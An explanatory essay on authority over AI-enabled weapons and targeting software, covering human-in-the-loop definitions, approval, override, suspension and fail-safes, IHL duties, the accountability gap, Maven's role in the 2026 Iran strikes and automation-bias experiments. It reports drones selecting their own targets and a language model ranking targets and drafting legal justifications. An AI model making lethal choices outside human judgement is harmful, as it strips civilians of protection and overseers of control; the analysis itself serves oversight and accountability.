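# Who may override, suspend or resume AI-enabled weapons and decision-support systems, and where automatic fail-safes fit

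## The systems, the people in charge and the decisions they make

Armed forces now use software at two points in an attack. Some programs sort sensor data and propose targets, and a person then decides what to do about them. Others run inside the weapon, where they can recognise a target and steer the weapon into it, in some cases without anyone confirming the choice. Several people hold different powers over any such system. Officials approve its purchase, a commander deploys it, an operator may be able to recall it, and someone else may be able to ground the whole fleet. States have argued in Geneva for more than a decade over special rules for autonomous weapons, and in November 2026 they gave their expert group two more years, the Turkish outlet Anews reported. For now, the powers to control these systems come mostly from national rules and chains of command, under the general law of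 armed conflict.

### Four classes of system

These systems are usually classified by the role a person still has in choosing the target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that, under the US definitions, a crude machine can therefore count as fully autonomous while a very sophisticated one does not. Those definitions come from the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

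A decision-support system sorts information or proposes targets and actions but does not itself release a weapon. One example is Ukraine's Delta, which volunteers started in 2016 as a digital map for soldiers in the Donbas. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Delta now merges feeds from drones, satellites, acoustic sensors and civilian reports, and runs AI on live video. The nearest American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon made a formal programme in March 2026. CSIS wants governments to treat such software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right once it can select targets and direct force without an operator. A successor to Delta might one day meet that definition, but today's version does not, since CSIS counts three to six people behind a typical strike by one small drone in Ukraine, including a commander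 who decides to engage.

A semi-autonomous weapon system attacks only targets or target groups that a human operator has selected. Fire-and-forget missiles are semi-autonomous because the operator picks the target, even though the missile then homes in without further help. Many loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find or receive a target and then dive into it, are also semi-autonomous. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could keep chasing a selected target after the data link failed, but operators largely piloted it until the final dive, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

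Whether a human selected a weapon's targets can depend on what counts as a target group. Under the Department of Defense directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks qualifies, but a model of tank does not. Just Security describes a less clear case. A brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter to find cover before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is no longer clear that a human selected what they hit.

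An operator-supervised weapon system is an autonomous weapon system that an operator can watch and stop while it works. Under the American definition, the operator must be able to end an engagement (one attack on one target or selected group) before the damage becomes unacceptable. The US arms maker Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as able to run an entire mission, with an operator who steps in if something goes wrong. Users have apparently kept more control than that. In a 2023 interview that Just Security cites, Anduril's chief executive said the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage, which makes the drone semi-autonomous when it is used that way.

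An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, which finds and destroys radar emitters, arguably met this definition in the early 1990s. On 6 July 2026, in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, a small Russian drone missed what was probably its target, the propane tanks at a petrol station, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Its operators had sent it to the area without designating a target, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation. The drones in that attack carried cameras but no antenna for communicating with an operator. These findings rest on wreckage that Ukrainian commanders and outside specialists examined, and Russia has not publicly confirmed them, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What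 Gets Hit?* notes.

Even at Zaporizhzhia, people made most of the choices that led to the deaths. Someone chose the petrol station and the hour, and someone trained the software to look for a certain kind of object, but no person chose the particular object.

### In, on and out of the loop

Many writers use a shorthand for these classes. A weapon with a human "in the loop" attacks only what a person has selected. A weapon with a human "on the loop" attacks unless a person watching halts it. A weapon with the human "out of the loop" selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. The Congressional Research Service matches the three phrases to semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

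Phrases such as "human in the loop" have no agreed legal meaning, as Outlook India points out, and their everyday meaning shifts. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the resulting report on NDTV, describes a "human in the loop" system as one "in which a human initiates actions". Read literally, that wording counts a soldier who launches a Harpy and walks away as in the loop, even though the soldier has not selected a target.

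Even if everyone agreed on what "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean, the question of who has authority would remain almost entirely open, because the phrases describe only one person's role at the moment of attack. An army can run the Altius with its operator in the loop or on it. Whoever may switch between the two has more power than the operator, but none of the three phrases identifies that person. In the drone crews that CSIS describes, the pilot is fully in the loop, but the commander decides whether to strike. A general who can ground every drone of a type may never be in or on the loop.

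The labels can also make human involvement look smaller than it is. US policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which the Congressional Research Service explains as human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can make all of those decisions before launching a weapon that then runs with the human out of the loop.

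### The people, and the law they work under

Several people make decisions about an AI-enabled system. The designer determines what it can do, including which objects it recognises, what the operator sees on the screen and whether there is an abort command. The approving official decides whether forces may develop, field or use it. For most new autonomous weapons in the United States, several senior officials must agree. The commander orders its use in an operation, and the operator switches it on, watches it and stops it where the design allows. The legal adviser reviews a weapon before the army acquires it and may also advise on particular attacks, but usually cannot order or forbid one.

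The sixth is the supplier, the company that builds the system and often keeps updating it. It appears in no chain of command, so its power is easy to overlook. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US security agencies to write contracts under which no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system the agencies rely on, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. Such clauses suggest that some suppliers can do these things.

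One person may fill two of these roles, and several people may share one. Outlook India reports that, according to the Israeli military, its analysts identify targets, authorised officers approve them and operational commanders decide whether to strike. The military's account leaves open how closely each person examines a target. "Approve" here means clearing one target, whereas approving a system is a wider decision that may cover thousands of attacks.

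Commanders and their legal advisers work under international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs how wars are fought. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to attack only the military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking that a target is a military objective and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be.

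All three rules require judgments about a particular attack, and autonomous weapons complicate these judgments in a way that guided missiles do not. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) attribute this to how the weapon is activated: its surroundings trigger it, so the user does not know exactly what it will hit, when or where. They argue that the user must still be reasonably certain of the weapon's effects in an attack and able to limit them as the law requires.

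### Six decisions

People who discuss "control" over these systems often have one of six decisions in mind and speak as if it settled the other five.

- Approving: an authorised person decides that forces may develop a system, field it, or use it in a given operation.
- Accepting residual risk: a named person accepts the risk that is left after all planned safety measures.
- Overriding: a person changes or stops what the system is doing during an operation.
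- Suspending: a person takes a system, one of its functions or a whole fleet out of use until someone decides otherwise.
- Resuming: a person returns the suspended system or function to use.
- Setting a fail-safe: a person decides in advance that the system will put itself into a safe state when a stated condition arises, without a fresh command. The safe state may be holding fire, returning, disarming or self-destruction.

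These decisions differ in timing and reach. An override may save one building but leave the fault in place for the next mission, whereas a suspension removes the danger from every mission along with whatever protection the weapon gave. Approval permits use but does not by itself establish who accepted the risk of a known defect. Setting a fail-safe differs from the other decisions because the person who makes it may be asleep when the mechanism acts. It is a form of pre-authorisation, in which a person decides beforehand what a system may or must do if something happens.

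Different people can make the decisions about a weapon, as the case of counter-drone weapons shows. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, ordered his department to get these weapons to troops faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, a joint task force coordinates safety reviews under his memorandum, and legal reviews should take no more than ten days. Approving authorities can grant a time-limited approval where testing points to low or manageable risk, while commanders weigh the risk of using the weapon alongside the risk of delay. The rules on operational use do not change, so a faster approval gives a crew no new permission to fire.

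Suppose one of these weapons reaches an air base. An approving authority has cleared it for six months, and the base commander has signed for the remaining risk. The service's engineers have set it to hold fire whenever it loses track of friendly aircraft. The operator stops it as it turns towards a medical helicopter. She needs nobody's permission to do that, but she cannot ground the weapon at other bases. The service's safety office has that power and uses it, but only the service's chief may lift the suspension. An army could divide these powers differently and give one officer two or three of them. It would still have to say which ones, because the power to stop a single shot does not include the power to return a fleet to service.

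### An invented mission

One hypothetical mission involves all six decisions. A commander sends out 12 loitering munitions. The approval covers attacks only on radar vehicles, within a 10 km by 10 km area, for 40 minutes. One operator watches all 12 munitions over a data link that can fail.

This is an autonomous weapon system under the American definitions, although people have fixed the type of target, the area and the time. "Radar vehicles" is a type of target, not a specific target group, so no operator has selected the vehicles that the munitions will hit. The system is operator-supervised because the operator can watch and stop an attack while the link holds. That classification depends on the system's design, so it stays the same when the link drops, even though the operator can no longer intervene.

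That power is not very large even while the link works. If the operator divides the 40 minutes evenly, each munition gets 3 minutes and 20 seconds of attention, and it may find something while the operator is watching another. The box covers 100 square kilometres. At launch, the commander knows what sort of object the munitions will look for, where they may look and when they must stop, but not which vehicle they will find or who will be standing next to it half an hour later.

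Boulanin and colleagues class the limits on target, area and time as controls on the weapon's parameters of use, along with fail-safe mechanisms. The data link is part of another kind of control, in which a person supervises the weapon and intervenes where necessary. If the link fails in the 25th minute, any munition still in the air has 15 minutes of searching left, and what it does in that time depends on what people decided before launch.

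## Why a machine's output is not a human decision

Suppose one of those munitions, out of contact in its last 15 minutes, finds a radar vehicle and dives into it. The software picked the vehicle, but in law it did not make the decision to attack. That decision is lawful only if a person with authority has judged that the attack complies with IHL, and no machine's output can replace that judgement. This principle applies both to software that proposes a target to an officer and to a weapon that picks its own. It does not specify when the person must make the judgement, which for these munitions was before launch.

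### The argument, premise by premise

1. The law of war places duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and places none on machines.
2. Some of those duties are duties to judge, and only someone able to judge can carry them out.
3. What software produces is therefore evidence about a target, or a proposal to attack it.
4. So a person must adopt the output as their own decision before anyone may lawfully attack on the strength of it.

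The law binds people, not machines, which cannot sign a treaty or stand trial. This is the least disputed point, and the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) in Geneva has provisionally agreed on a sentence to this effect in its draft *Rolling text* (2025).

The duty to judge is the more important reason. In its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that distinction, proportionality and precautions all presuppose human judgement about the particular context. The people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must determine whether it is lawful, and they cannot delegate this to "machine processes".

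Proportionality shows why a machine's output is not a human decision. A program might estimate that a strike will destroy a radar and kill three bystanders. The law doesn't specify how many bystander deaths are acceptable for destroying a radar, so someone still has to decide whether three would be excessive for that radar on that day. A programmer could write a limit into the software, such as five deaths per radar, but then the programmer, or the officer who supplied the number, would have made the judgement without knowing anything about the attack.

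Soldiers routinely use machines to meet their duties, as when a gunner reads a distance off a rangefinder. Software can likewise help with questions of fact, such as how far away a vehicle is or what type it is, and may be the best evidence available on them. Whether to attack, given those facts, is a different question. Even if a program displayed the word "lawful" beside a target, that label would only be advice, like a human legal adviser's opinion, which does not itself launch an attack.

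The ICRC's position paper does not cover decision-support systems, but the argument applies to them too. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI includes such systems in its account of military AI and confirms that IHL applies to all means and methods of warfare. An officer has the same duties whether a proposal comes from a program or a sergeant.

### The principle in the Geneva texts

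By 2019, the expert group under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had adopted eleven guiding principles, which the United States helped to draft. Under these principles, humans cannot delegate their responsibility for complying with IHL to machines, according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy.

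The related point about who owes the duties took longer to settle. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work* describes an earlier chair's summary that listed it only as a possible basis for consensus. The December 2025 rolling text contains both points, including the wording that "responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly stressed the role of humans in the use of force as a way to ensure responsibility and accountability. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* transcript records the chair telling delegates that the report also includes measures on responsibility and accountability.

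The sentence about transfer rules out the excuse that nobody is to blame because the system chose the target. It does not establish that anybody judged the attack, since an army can keep responsibility with a human simply by naming an officer. Another passage of the rolling text comes closer to the duty to judge because it calls for a human to assess the legal obligations, but it appears among measures that states "should" take.

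Governments also disagree about how much judgement the law requires. The Lieber Institute reports that in March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, Türkiye said that references to control and human judgement create no standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. Both positions are compatible with the principle, which concerns who must judge.

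### When approval is a decision

*The End of the Loop*, by the US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), objects that the phrase "in the loop" sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement. An officer who clicks "approve" without looking at the screen is therefore still in the loop. No treaty lists the conditions under which an approval counts as a decision, but five follow from the duty to judge.

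The approver needs to know the facts that determine whether an attack is lawful, such as what the object is, how the system identified it, how old the data are and who is nearby. A confidence score alone is not enough, because it covers only the object and not any civilians near it.

She also needs to understand what the output means and how often it is wrong in conditions like the current ones. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) defends provisions in the group's July 2026 draft report that would require autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, and to be tested in realistic and variable conditions. The GGE on LAWS had already listed understandable interfaces and training in its rolling text.

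The time an operator needs to make a decision depends on the attack. When a missile is closing on a warship, the operator has only seconds, but the choice is simple. When the target is a house with unknown occupants, the operator may need to watch it for hours. Israeli operators reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each person the Lavender system proposed as a target, which would be ample time to decide about the missile but far too little to assess the house.

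The person who approves an attack must have the authority to refuse it. A clerk who is only allowed to confirm is passing on someone else's decision. A refusal must also have an effect. The power to refuse is worth little if the attack goes ahead anyway, or if the software sends the same target to a colleague with no record of the refusal.

A practical test that combines the five is whether this person, with what she knew and the time she had, could have reached the opposite answer and thereby stopped the attack. If not, the software is still not the decision-maker. Either whoever designed the process made the real decision, or nobody made one.

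### Hard cases

Suppose an officer approves a list of 100 names that software has proposed for attack. If the software is right about any one name 95 times in 100 and its errors are independent, she should expect five wrong names, and the chance that the whole list is right is about 0.6 per cent. Unless she checks the names, she is approving a process that she knows will probably lead to attacks on about five wrong people, and she cannot tell which five. The duty to take feasible precautions applies to each attack, so signing the list does not fulfil it if she could have checked the names individually. A single signature could record 100 decisions if she had checked each name first, which would take five hours at three minutes a name. If she signed after ten minutes, she would have spent an average of six seconds on each.

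A commander who approves a type of target, such as radar vehicles, may never see any of the targets. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day of the September session, the chair of the expert group distinguished between a chosen formation and a type of target, much as the US directive does. A commander who approves only a type can still have made a decision, but that decision covers every attack that might follow. The ICRC holds that the commander must ensure that any possible strike would be lawful, throughout the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes after activation.

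For the 12 munitions, this means she has to find out whether there is a clinic anywhere in the 100 square kilometres and judge whether a strike on a radar vehicle parked beside it would be disproportionate. If it would, she has to shrink the area or change the hours until she no longer has reason to expect such a strike. The class of target she chooses also matters. The ICRC points out that a military radar is a military objective by nature, whereas a civilian bus that briefly carried soldiers may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes.

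Some approval procedures make it harder to reject a target than to accept one. An operator might be able to accept a proposed target with one click but have to write a reason and call a superior to reject it. She has the authority to refuse, and her refusal takes effect, but the procedure demands a reason for the wrong decision. IHL requires the attacker to verify the target as far as feasible, so the decision to attack is the one that needs a reason. An army may have good grounds to ask why an operator let an incoming missile through, but it can also ask for reasons when she approves a target. How far a procedure that makes refusal harder turns approval into a formality is partly an empirical question, and experiments on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking) have some bearing on it. But if operators lose their careers for refusing, their authority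 to refuse is only formal.

For some autonomous weapons, activation is the last human act. The five conditions then apply at activation, and refusing means not launching. Activation can be a real decision, a form of pre-authorisation, if the person who orders it can anticipate and limit what follows. It is no longer a real decision if the weapon can change its own task. The ICRC warns that machine learning that alters how a weapon functions after activation may make the weapon indiscriminate, because the user can no longer predict its effects. Under the rolling text, states would ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention.

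A commander's decision can also be sound at launch and become wrong during the mission. Suppose refugees whom nobody could have expected enter the empty area in the 30th minute. The link is already down, so nobody can fulfil the duty to call off the attack. Short missions reduce this danger, since a commander can foresee the next 40 minutes far better than the next 40 hours.

### Objections

A formal approval is not enough, because an officer can sign it without judging the attack. Her signature does make clear that she is responsible, and she cannot then blame the software. But if she signed without reading, she is responsible precisely because she failed to judge the attack, and her approval did nothing to verify the target.

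The campaign group Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) goes further and holds that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. This seems too strong as a statement of law, because a state remains responsible for its decisions about a weapon however little control one operator had. It is more persuasive as a point about fairness, because an officer who has six seconds to review each name may take the blame for a process her superiors designed.

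A harder objection is that people judge no better than machines, and sometimes worse. Tired soldiers, for example, also misidentify vehicles. Miller, a US Army lawyer, accepts part of this objection in *Command Responsibility* (2021). He argues that if tests showed that an anti-tank weapon mistook other objects for tanks far less often than humans do, a commander might lawfully use it with minimal controls, and using it might even help her meet her duty to take precautions.

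The principle survives this objection because it does not depend on human accuracy. A commander may rely on the better instrument, and no one has to second-guess each identification on a hunch. But someone must still decide that tests on one battlefield are a good guide to the next, and that destroying the tank is worth the expected harm. If software one day weighed civilian harm better than officers do, the legal argument would still hold, since the duties would still bind people. But the law itself would be harder to defend on the ground that it protects civilians.

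A software filter that shows a commander 30 vehicles out of 3,000 has arguably made most of the decision before she looks. For the 2,970 she never sees, the filter has at most prevented an attack, which can be a serious military failure but is not an unlawful attack. The concern is stronger when the filter hides reasons to hold fire, for example by showing a truck but not the school behind it. Her approval is then inadequate because she lacks information she needs, even if she studies the screen for an hour.

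DiNapoli complains that talk of a human in the loop ignores the human decisions made earlier. Someone chose what the screen leaves out and how confident the program must be before it proposes a target. Lowering that threshold can add hundreds of names to a list even if the facts have not changed. The remedy is to scrutinize those settings as closely as the approvals that depend on them.

### The accountability gap and command responsibility

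Even when everyone involved has judged carefully, a weapon may kill someone in a way that would be a war crime if a soldier did it on purpose. The designer may have tested the weapon, the approving official relied on the tests, the commander set sensible limits and the operator seen nothing wrong. If none of them had the knowledge or intent that criminal guilt requires, no one can be convicted for the death, a problem known as the accountability gap.

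Command responsibility fills part of this gap. It makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their forces if they knew or should have known of them and failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, report and punish them. Miller explains that, under the "should have known" standard, commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and may not rely on assurances they should have recognised as unreliable. The doctrine applies to every level of command and to senior civilian leaders.

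Miller builds his definition of meaningful human control on this. A commander needs to understand the weapon and explain it to her forces, limit at least when and where it operates, and be able to investigate when it does something unexpected. Blame falls on whoever could have prevented a mistake. If she uses the weapon badly because headquarters overstated its reliability, headquarters may answer for failing to train her properly, or she may answer herself if she should have known better.

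Some lawyers see a loophole where a weapon does something that nobody could have foreseen. Miller replies that all military technology carries this risk, and that an action is unforeseeable only the first time it happens. If a satellite-guided bomb goes astray because of an unexpected fault, the pilot and commander have probably not broken the law, but the commander must find out why and try to prevent a repeat. If she ignores the fault and keeps using the bombs where it might recur, she may be criminally liable.

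That reply is sound for a single fault in a stable design but weaker for software. A weapon might mistake a tractor for a radar vehicle in snow and a water tanker for one in fog. Investigators could count the second mistake as a repeat of the first fault or as a new one, depending on how broadly they describe the fault. An update can also make old test results a poor guide to how the weapon will behave. A large fleet could have many accidents that each count as the first of their kind.

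Command responsibility is also limited because it makes commanders answer for crimes by subordinates, and a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit a crime. If the operator launched it in good faith, there may be no underlying crime for the commander to have prevented or punished. Prosecutors can still pursue the commander if she launched recklessly, neglected training or failed to investigate, but they may not be able to hold her responsible for the deaths. The state also remains responsible, and under the rolling text states must have effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents that may involve violations.

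An investigation is of little use if nobody can work out why the software acted as it did. Miller concedes that AI's complexity can make this difficult or impossible, and he thinks lawful use requires systems whose reasoning people can review. If people cannot review a weapon's reasoning, he writes, commanders will probably have to restrict it to far fewer circumstances or stop using it.

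## Keeping human approval real when software proposes the target

When software only proposes a target, several people can still reject it before anyone fires. Whether their approval amounts to a decision depends on what they know, how much time they have and whether a refusal takes effect. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US armed forces, is a useful test case because officials have demonstrated it in public and the press has covered its use in the 2026 war with Iran.

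### One target's path through Maven

The Pentagon started Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, according to *AI at War* (Newsmax, 2026). The software now covers most of the work between spotting an object and striking it. The Pentagon's AI chief says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October 2026, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026).

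Take an invented target, a warehouse that an eight-year-old intelligence record lists as an arms store. A furniture company has since moved in.

The targeting process starts with data. Maven combines more than 150 inputs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The analysts who maintain the intelligence databases can stop the attack at this stage by correcting the record, so that nobody later in the process sees the site listed as an arms store.

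Next, the software helps turn data into a proposed target. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes image-recognition software that detects people, vehicles and equipment, sorts them into friendly, enemy and civilian, and can propose up to 1,000 targets an hour. Truthdig's *Palantir’s ‘Workflow’ of AI-Directed Death* quotes a demonstration in which the Pentagon's AI chief moved a detection into the targeting process with a "left click, right click, left click". A user who doubts a detection can leave it out of that process.

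Imagery specialists and targeteers, the staff who prepare targets for attack, then check the proposal. They can reject the warehouse or ask for new pictures, and they are probably best placed to notice signs of civilian use, such as sofas on the loading dock. But they may not have long. Before the attack on Iran, Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, according to people involved in an internal Pentagon review who spoke to Bloomberg, the source for the Los Angeles Times report.

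Maven also recommends a weapon and presents the commander with options. A planner can reject the recommended weapon if its blast would reach the flats next door, but choosing a smaller bomb does not correct the mistake about the warehouse.

The legal adviser can object or ask for more facts, but she usually cannot forbid the strike. She may also be working from a machine's draft. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude ranked targets inside Maven and drafted a legal justification for each strike. If such a draft relies on the old record, it may carefully assess an arms store that no longer exists.

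The commander can approve, postpone or refuse. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, says humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The launch crew can also decline to fire if something looks wrong, although they may have little more than coordinates to go on. After launch, whether the attack can be stopped depends on the weapon and the time left.

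At least six people or teams could therefore have saved the furniture company. But most of them would have seen material that others had built on the same record. Adding a reviewer helps little if she can only confirm that the coordinates match the database.

US rules cover these steps less fully than they cover weapons. DiNapoli finds a gap in the rules for AI used in target development, when staff choose and study possible targets. The Pentagon's main directive on autonomy requires reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but Maven is neither. How closely anyone checks Maven's proposals depends mostly on targeting procedures and on how many people a headquarters assigns to the job.

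### Signs that approval becomes a formality

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. That averages one target every 86 seconds, but the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on review, because many people shared the work and staff had prepared some targets well in advance. If Maven put forward 1,000 targets an hour, as Sandboxx says it can, 50 analysts would have to work without a break to review each one for three minutes.

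Armies have been using the software to save staff as well as time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites research on an American unit in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. A headquarters could use the staff and time saved to check proposed targets. If it uses them to find more targets instead, each reviewer has more to approve.

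The software's proposals are not accurate enough to use without human checking. Military Times reports, from Pentagon data, that Maven identifies objects correctly roughly 60 per cent of the time. That figure is for objects in the software's inputs, and analysts may remove many of the mistakes before a commander sees a target.

The best-known claims that human approval is only nominal concern two Israeli systems used in Gaza. Lavender rates people as suspected militants, and Gospel proposes buildings as targets. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, reported in the Israeli magazine +972 that operators spent twenty seconds reviewing a Lavender target, mainly to check that the target was male. The officers also described errors in about 10 per cent of cases, a figure that Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats as a false-positive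 rate.

The Israeli military rejected this account. It told the Guardian that it used no AI system to identify militants, that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, Kahn and colleagues think the claim about seconds is probably wrong and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted.

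Outsiders cannot settle this without records of the reviews. But low confidence thresholds and short reviews can occur together, and low thresholds may even shorten reviews, since a longer list leaves the same staff less time for each name. The 10 per cent figure, even if it is right, describes people the system marked, so it does not show what share of the people killed were misidentified.

The evidence that software contributed to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 is weaker than headlines suggest. No published official finding establishes that it did. The Los Angeles Times reports that a UN fact-finding mission concluded the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, but that finding concerns the attacker's duty to verify, which applies whatever tools its staff used. The Pentagon had not released its own investigation by mid-October,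 according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

Unnamed officials involved in that investigation say that some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If the officials are right, some staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the intelligence had been checked.

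There is also little evidence about battlefield results. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose over the period, but more strikes or looser rules could also explain the rise, so it does not by itself show that reviewers were deferring to software.

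### Experiments on automation bias

Experiments can isolate that deference because the researchers know when the machine is wrong. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,016 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by a few features. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had ten rounds with 10 or 7 seconds each to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

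After most answers, participants received a recommendation and could change their minds. The survey attributed the recommendation to an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the source as extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomised these descriptions and whether the recommendation was right. In some rounds, participants got no recommendation and could not revise their answer.

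When participants could change their answer, they did so 23 per cent of the time. How often they switched after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a measure combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. In the researchers' model, the switching rate was 20 per cent among people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI.

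Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias, though, because it includes people who corrected a mistake. The result is therefore better evidence of who takes a machine's advice than of who relies on it too much. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, and people that unsure have good reason to take advice.

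Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the error. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Using a model, they estimated how often participants switched to the wrong answer when the AI's advice was wrong, in the easier rounds where they could check that advice against the picture. The estimated chance was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group. The 95 per cent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap.

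This is encouraging for armies, but it is hard to say what made the cadets better. They had also done much better in practice, with 77 per cent correct against 52 per cent, but the gap remains after adjusting for practice scores and AI background. Military training might explain it, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but so might the kind of student West Point admits or the three years between the surveys, when many people first used a chatbot.

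The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 44 or 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a much more common error than deference. That figure looks inflated, because the trials counted seem to include some in which cadets already agreed with the correct advice and had nothing to change. The paper describes these as trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, and it counts 516 of them for the cadets. But the 236 cadets had five easier rounds each and received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, so there were only about 520 easier rounds with AI advice in total.

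Distrusting the software can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues recount that in 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it. A safeguard that only teaches officers to doubt the machine could cause more such accidents.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the source as extensively tested. The researchers had randomised whether the advice was right, so that source was no more reliable than the other. Kahn and colleagues take the result as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but the cadets were responding to a description and would presumably have responded to a false one. An army that tells its officers how well a system has performed needs to be sure the numbers come from conditions like those the officers face.

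Both experiments differ from targeting in ways that probably matter. Participants gave their own answer before seeing the advice, but a Maven user often starts from the software's proposal. Answering first may make people harder to sway, so the experiments could understate the problem. Neither experiment measured errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Officials describe this kind of error in the Minab case. Neither experiment tested advice from a language model, which can give a fluent reason for a wrong answer.

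### An illustrative calculation

In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 targets, 10 per cent of them wrong. One reviewer spends 20 seconds on each target and finishes in about five and a half hours. She never rejects a correct proposal.

| | She catches 30% of errors | She catches 80% of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals she stops | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong proposals that reach a strike | 70 | 20 |
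| Correct proposals that reach a strike | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong targets as a share of strikes | 7.2% | 2.2% |

Even the better reviewer approves 20 wrong targets. If she also rejected a tenth of the correct proposals, the army would lose 90 real targets, and commanders might press her to be less strict.

A second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one misses. If two reviewers each catch 30 per cent of errors independently, 49 of every 100 wrong targets get past both. If both work from the same outdated record and miss the same errors, 70 get through, as many as with one reviewer. It would take five reviewers who each catch 30 per cent, and who miss errors independently, to do better than one who catches 80 per cent.

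More accurate software may not reduce mistaken strikes as much as it reduces errors. Suppose an update halves the errors to 50, but the reviewer relaxes and catches only 60 per cent of them. Twenty wrong targets still reach a strike, the same number as before. This worry is realistic, because a research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently very accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied.

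### Safeguards and the evidence for them

An independent second source is the most direct protection against a bad record. Before approving the warehouse, someone has to look at evidence from outside the proposal, such as a recent photograph or the furniture company's website. A second program that reads the same database is not an independent source. NDTV reports that some targeting experts want automatic checks against public sites such as Google Maps, with people reviewing anything odd. Staff with a different task can provide a similar check. Civilian-harm specialists map who lives and works around a target, but the Los Angeles Times reports that Centcom's team shrank from ten people to one after cuts.

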